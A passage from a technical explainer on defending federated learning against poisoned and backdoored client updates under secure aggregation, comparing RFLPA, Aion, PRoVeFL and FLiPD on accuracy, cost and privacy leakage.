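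The check on clients is still needed with error correction, because if a client deals inconsistent shares, honest share-holders return totals that do not fit one polynomial. The decoder may then fail or treat honest share-holders as faulty.

### Why harmful updates are hard to find

Sending a harmful update is called *poisoning*. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or make it fail in a particular way. In a *backdoor* attack, the model behaves normally except on inputs with a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photo. A poisoned update can have valid shares, just as a dishonest voter in Benaloh's election could correctly share the number 50.

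A server that sees the individual updates can look for suspicious ones. *PRoVeFL* describes several common rules, each of which requires a different calculation.

| Rule | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Rejects or shrinks updates above a certain length | The length of each update |
| Krum | Keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours | Distances between all pairs of updates, sorted |
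| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest values of each entry and averages the rest | All clients' values, sorted entry by entry |
| FLTrust | Gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one the server computed on clean data | The length of each update and its similarity to the server's |

Secure aggregation hides the updates from defenders as well as attackers. Share-holders can easily compute weighted sums of an update's entries, but they cannot tell from these how large the update is. For example, the entries of (0, 0) and (1,000, −1,000) both sum to 0. Any fixed weighted sum has this problem, because large positive and negative terms can cancel.

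Ordinary shares are enough to compute the *dot product* of an update with a public vector (the sum of the products of matching entries), because it is a weighted sum of the update's entries. Turning the dot product into a measure of similarity also requires the update's length, which depends on the squares of its entries. Squaring a shared number raises the degree of its polynomial. Sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes even more work.

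One way to limit the damage is to have clients prove that their updates stay within a bound, such as a maximum length, although a harmful update of ordinary length would still pass. EIFFeL, which Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues presented in 2022, is an early example, and ELSA and ACORN followed in 2023. ACORN uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else, so the server learns only whether an update passes. *PRoVeFL* classifies EIFFeL as a single-server system that withstands malicious clients but not a malicious server. It also criticises all three systems for using the previous global update as a reference instead of the distribution of the current updates.

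### RFLPA: similarity to a trusted update

RFLPA checks each update's direction as well as its length by applying FLTrust's rule to packed Shamir shares. The threat model lets any number of clients send poisoned updates. The server may try to learn private data, including by altering messages, and may collude with fewer than t clients. Clients sign their messages with keys from a trusted third party. The server needs a small set of clean training examples (200 in the experiments). A round has four steps.

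1. The server computes its own update $g_0$ on the clean examples and sends it to the clients. Each client trains, scales its update to the length of $g_0$, and sends packed shares with commitments to the other clients.
2. Each client multiplies the shares it holds to get shares of every update's squared length and of its dot product with $g_0$. It splits these results into new shares and distributes them.
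3. The clients combine the new shares and send the results to the server. The server recovers both numbers for each client, rejects updates longer than $g_0$, and calculates trust scores.
4. The clients weight their shares of the updates by the trust scores and add them. The server recovers the weighted sum.

For an update $x_i$ that the client has scaled correctly, the trust score is

$$\max\left(0, \frac{x_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_0 \rVert^2}\right)$$

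If the server's update is (3, 4), a client that submits (4, 3) gets a score of 24/25, or 0.96. A client that submits (−3, −4), which points the opposite way, gets 0 and has no influence. A client that submits (300, 400) fails the length check. Clients round their entries towards zero, so rounding never makes an honest update too long.

Packing makes the second and third steps more complicated. If the clients sent their products directly to the server, the server would recover several partial dot products instead of one total. In the paper's example, with the vectors (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1), it would recover 0, 15 and −9. After the clients share their results again, the server recovers only the sum, 6. This resharing also brings the degree of the polynomials back down.

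Mai and colleagues tested the system with 100 clients per round. In the tests on CIFAR-10 photos, attackers either sent random updates or trained on deliberately wrong labels. BREA, an earlier system by So, Güler and Avestimehr, runs a distance rule on verifiable Shamir shares.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | BREA | RFLPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| 30% send random updates | 13% | 68% | 69% |
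| 30% use wrong labels | 59% | 65% | 69% |

RFLPA also resisted two backdoor attacks. In one, 30% of the clients enlarged their poisoned updates. On images with the trigger, accuracy was 19% with plain averaging and 69% with RFLPA.

These results are good, but none of the attacks was designed to get past the trust score. A harmful update is still counted if it has an ordinary length and points in roughly the same direction as the server's update. Mai and colleagues prove that the model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of attackers, but the proof assumes a much simpler error function than that of a neural network. The proof also assumes that the clean examples and the clients' data come from the same distribution.

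Honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) notes that earlier defences with secure aggregation were suitable when clients had similar data. Mai and colleagues tested RFLPA on very uneven data that changed during training. When 30% of clients sent random updates, RFLPA's accuracy on MNIST fell from 96% to 90%, while the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 29%.

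The checks reveal more than secure aggregation alone does. The server learns each client's trust score as well as the global update, and it sends the scores to all the clients. In the security proof, only these scores and the global update count as revealed, but the server also recovers the exact squared lengths and dot products, including negative dot products, for which the score is 0.

For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each RFLPA client transfers about 82.5 MB per round, regardless of the number of clients, while BREA needs 1,910 MB with 300 clients. The main obstacle is computation time. With 300 clients, each RFLPA client computes for 24.5 minutes per round and the server for 15. With 400, the client's time rises to 43 minutes. This is far too slow for phones, though a small group of institutions might accept it.

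The multiplications also reduce the number of wrong shares that can be tolerated. In the main experiments, they double the degree of the polynomials from 40 to 80. By the condition for Reed–Solomon codes, 100 shares then allow nine errors if no clients drop out, and none if 20 drop out.

### Aion: checking updates through small masks

In Aion, Liu and colleagues avoid products by having the aggregators measure the length of the masked update and reject it if it is too long. This works only if the mask is small, so clients scale their masks to a fraction of the largest entry in the previous global update, typically 10% or 20%. The length limit changes each round and usually falls as updates shrink during training.

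Aion assumes that fewer than a third of the aggregators are malicious and that at least two clients in a round are honest. In the main tests, attackers multiplied their poisoned updates by 20 to plant a targeted error. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photos, none of the attacks succeeded, even when half the clients were malicious. With a larger model of 6.6 million parameters, the attack success rate stayed below 2.6% as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious.

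Liu and colleagues also varied the multiplier with 10% attackers. Aion filtered out all poisoned updates for multipliers from 1.25 to 12.5, while ACORN's limit let some through on Fashion-MNIST when the multiplier was below 7.5. They attribute Aion's advantage to masks making poisoned updates longer, but this explanation is incomplete because masks lengthen honest updates too. They tested only enlarged updates, so the results show little about attackers who keep their updates at a normal length.

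With 1,024 clients, the filter raises an aggregator's computing time per round only from 75 to 78 milliseconds. For a model with 6.7 million parameters and 256 clients, a whole round takes 74 seconds, including 64 seconds of training. ACORN takes 172 seconds in the same setup.

Small masks weaken privacy because they only blur the update. If masks lie between −0.3 and 0.3, an uploaded entry of 2 must come from a true value between 1.7 and 2.3. With the filter on, the aggregators therefore learn approximate individual updates, not just the sum. Liu and colleagues support their privacy claim with an experiment in which an attacker tried to rebuild images from masked updates and got blurred results. This is evidence that the masks resist one kind of attack, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

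Larger masks would hide more but make the filter less reliable. On CIFAR-10, Aion stopped every attack only when the mask was below 25% of the reference value. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% attackers, the limit was 20%. An operator who needs strong confidentiality should therefore use Aion without this filter, but the model is then open to poisoning.

### Filters on several servers

Systems with several servers can run more complicated rules, because the servers do the calculations instead of the clients. *PRoVeFL* supports Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and others. It replaces Shamir shares with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Sorting encrypted numbers is very slow, so the clients first multiply their encrypted updates by a common random number that nobody knows. The servers calculate the values they need for the rule, decrypt them in this disguised form, and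 compare them as ordinary numbers.

Multiplying the values by a common positive number preserves their order, so comparisons remain correct. It also preserves their ratios, which reveals more to the servers than which updates passed. For example, disguised values of 600 and 200 show that one true value is three times the other.

Clients can verify that the servers applied the rule correctly, as long as one server is honest. *PRoVeFL* reports running times up to 100 times shorter than Prio's and 10 times shorter than ELSA's. Even when applied correctly, each rule has its own weaknesses. Krum and trimmed mean, for example, both need an upper limit on the number of attackers in advance.

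FLiPD, a two-server system by Chandran and colleagues, reveals less. Its outlier filter, which causes most of the traffic between the servers, counts the bits in which two updates differ. This is easy to compute because the servers hold XOR shares. For each client, the filter adds up the differences from all the other clients, then excludes the client if its total is more than two standard deviations from the average. The servers do this on secret-shared data and never learn which updates they have excluded, or how many.

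FLiPD assumes that malicious clients manipulate only their updates and otherwise follow the protocol, and that the two servers are curious but do not collude. Chandran and colleagues cite earlier work in which this way of counting differences still worked when most clients were malicious. But that work compared each update with a trusted base model, which FLiPD does not use.

Without such a reference, a large group of attackers can shift the average and widen the spread. At most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from the average, so FLiPD's filter can never exclude more than a quarter of the clients, however many are malicious. When nobody attacks, it still excludes about 5% of honest clients if their totals follow a bell curve.
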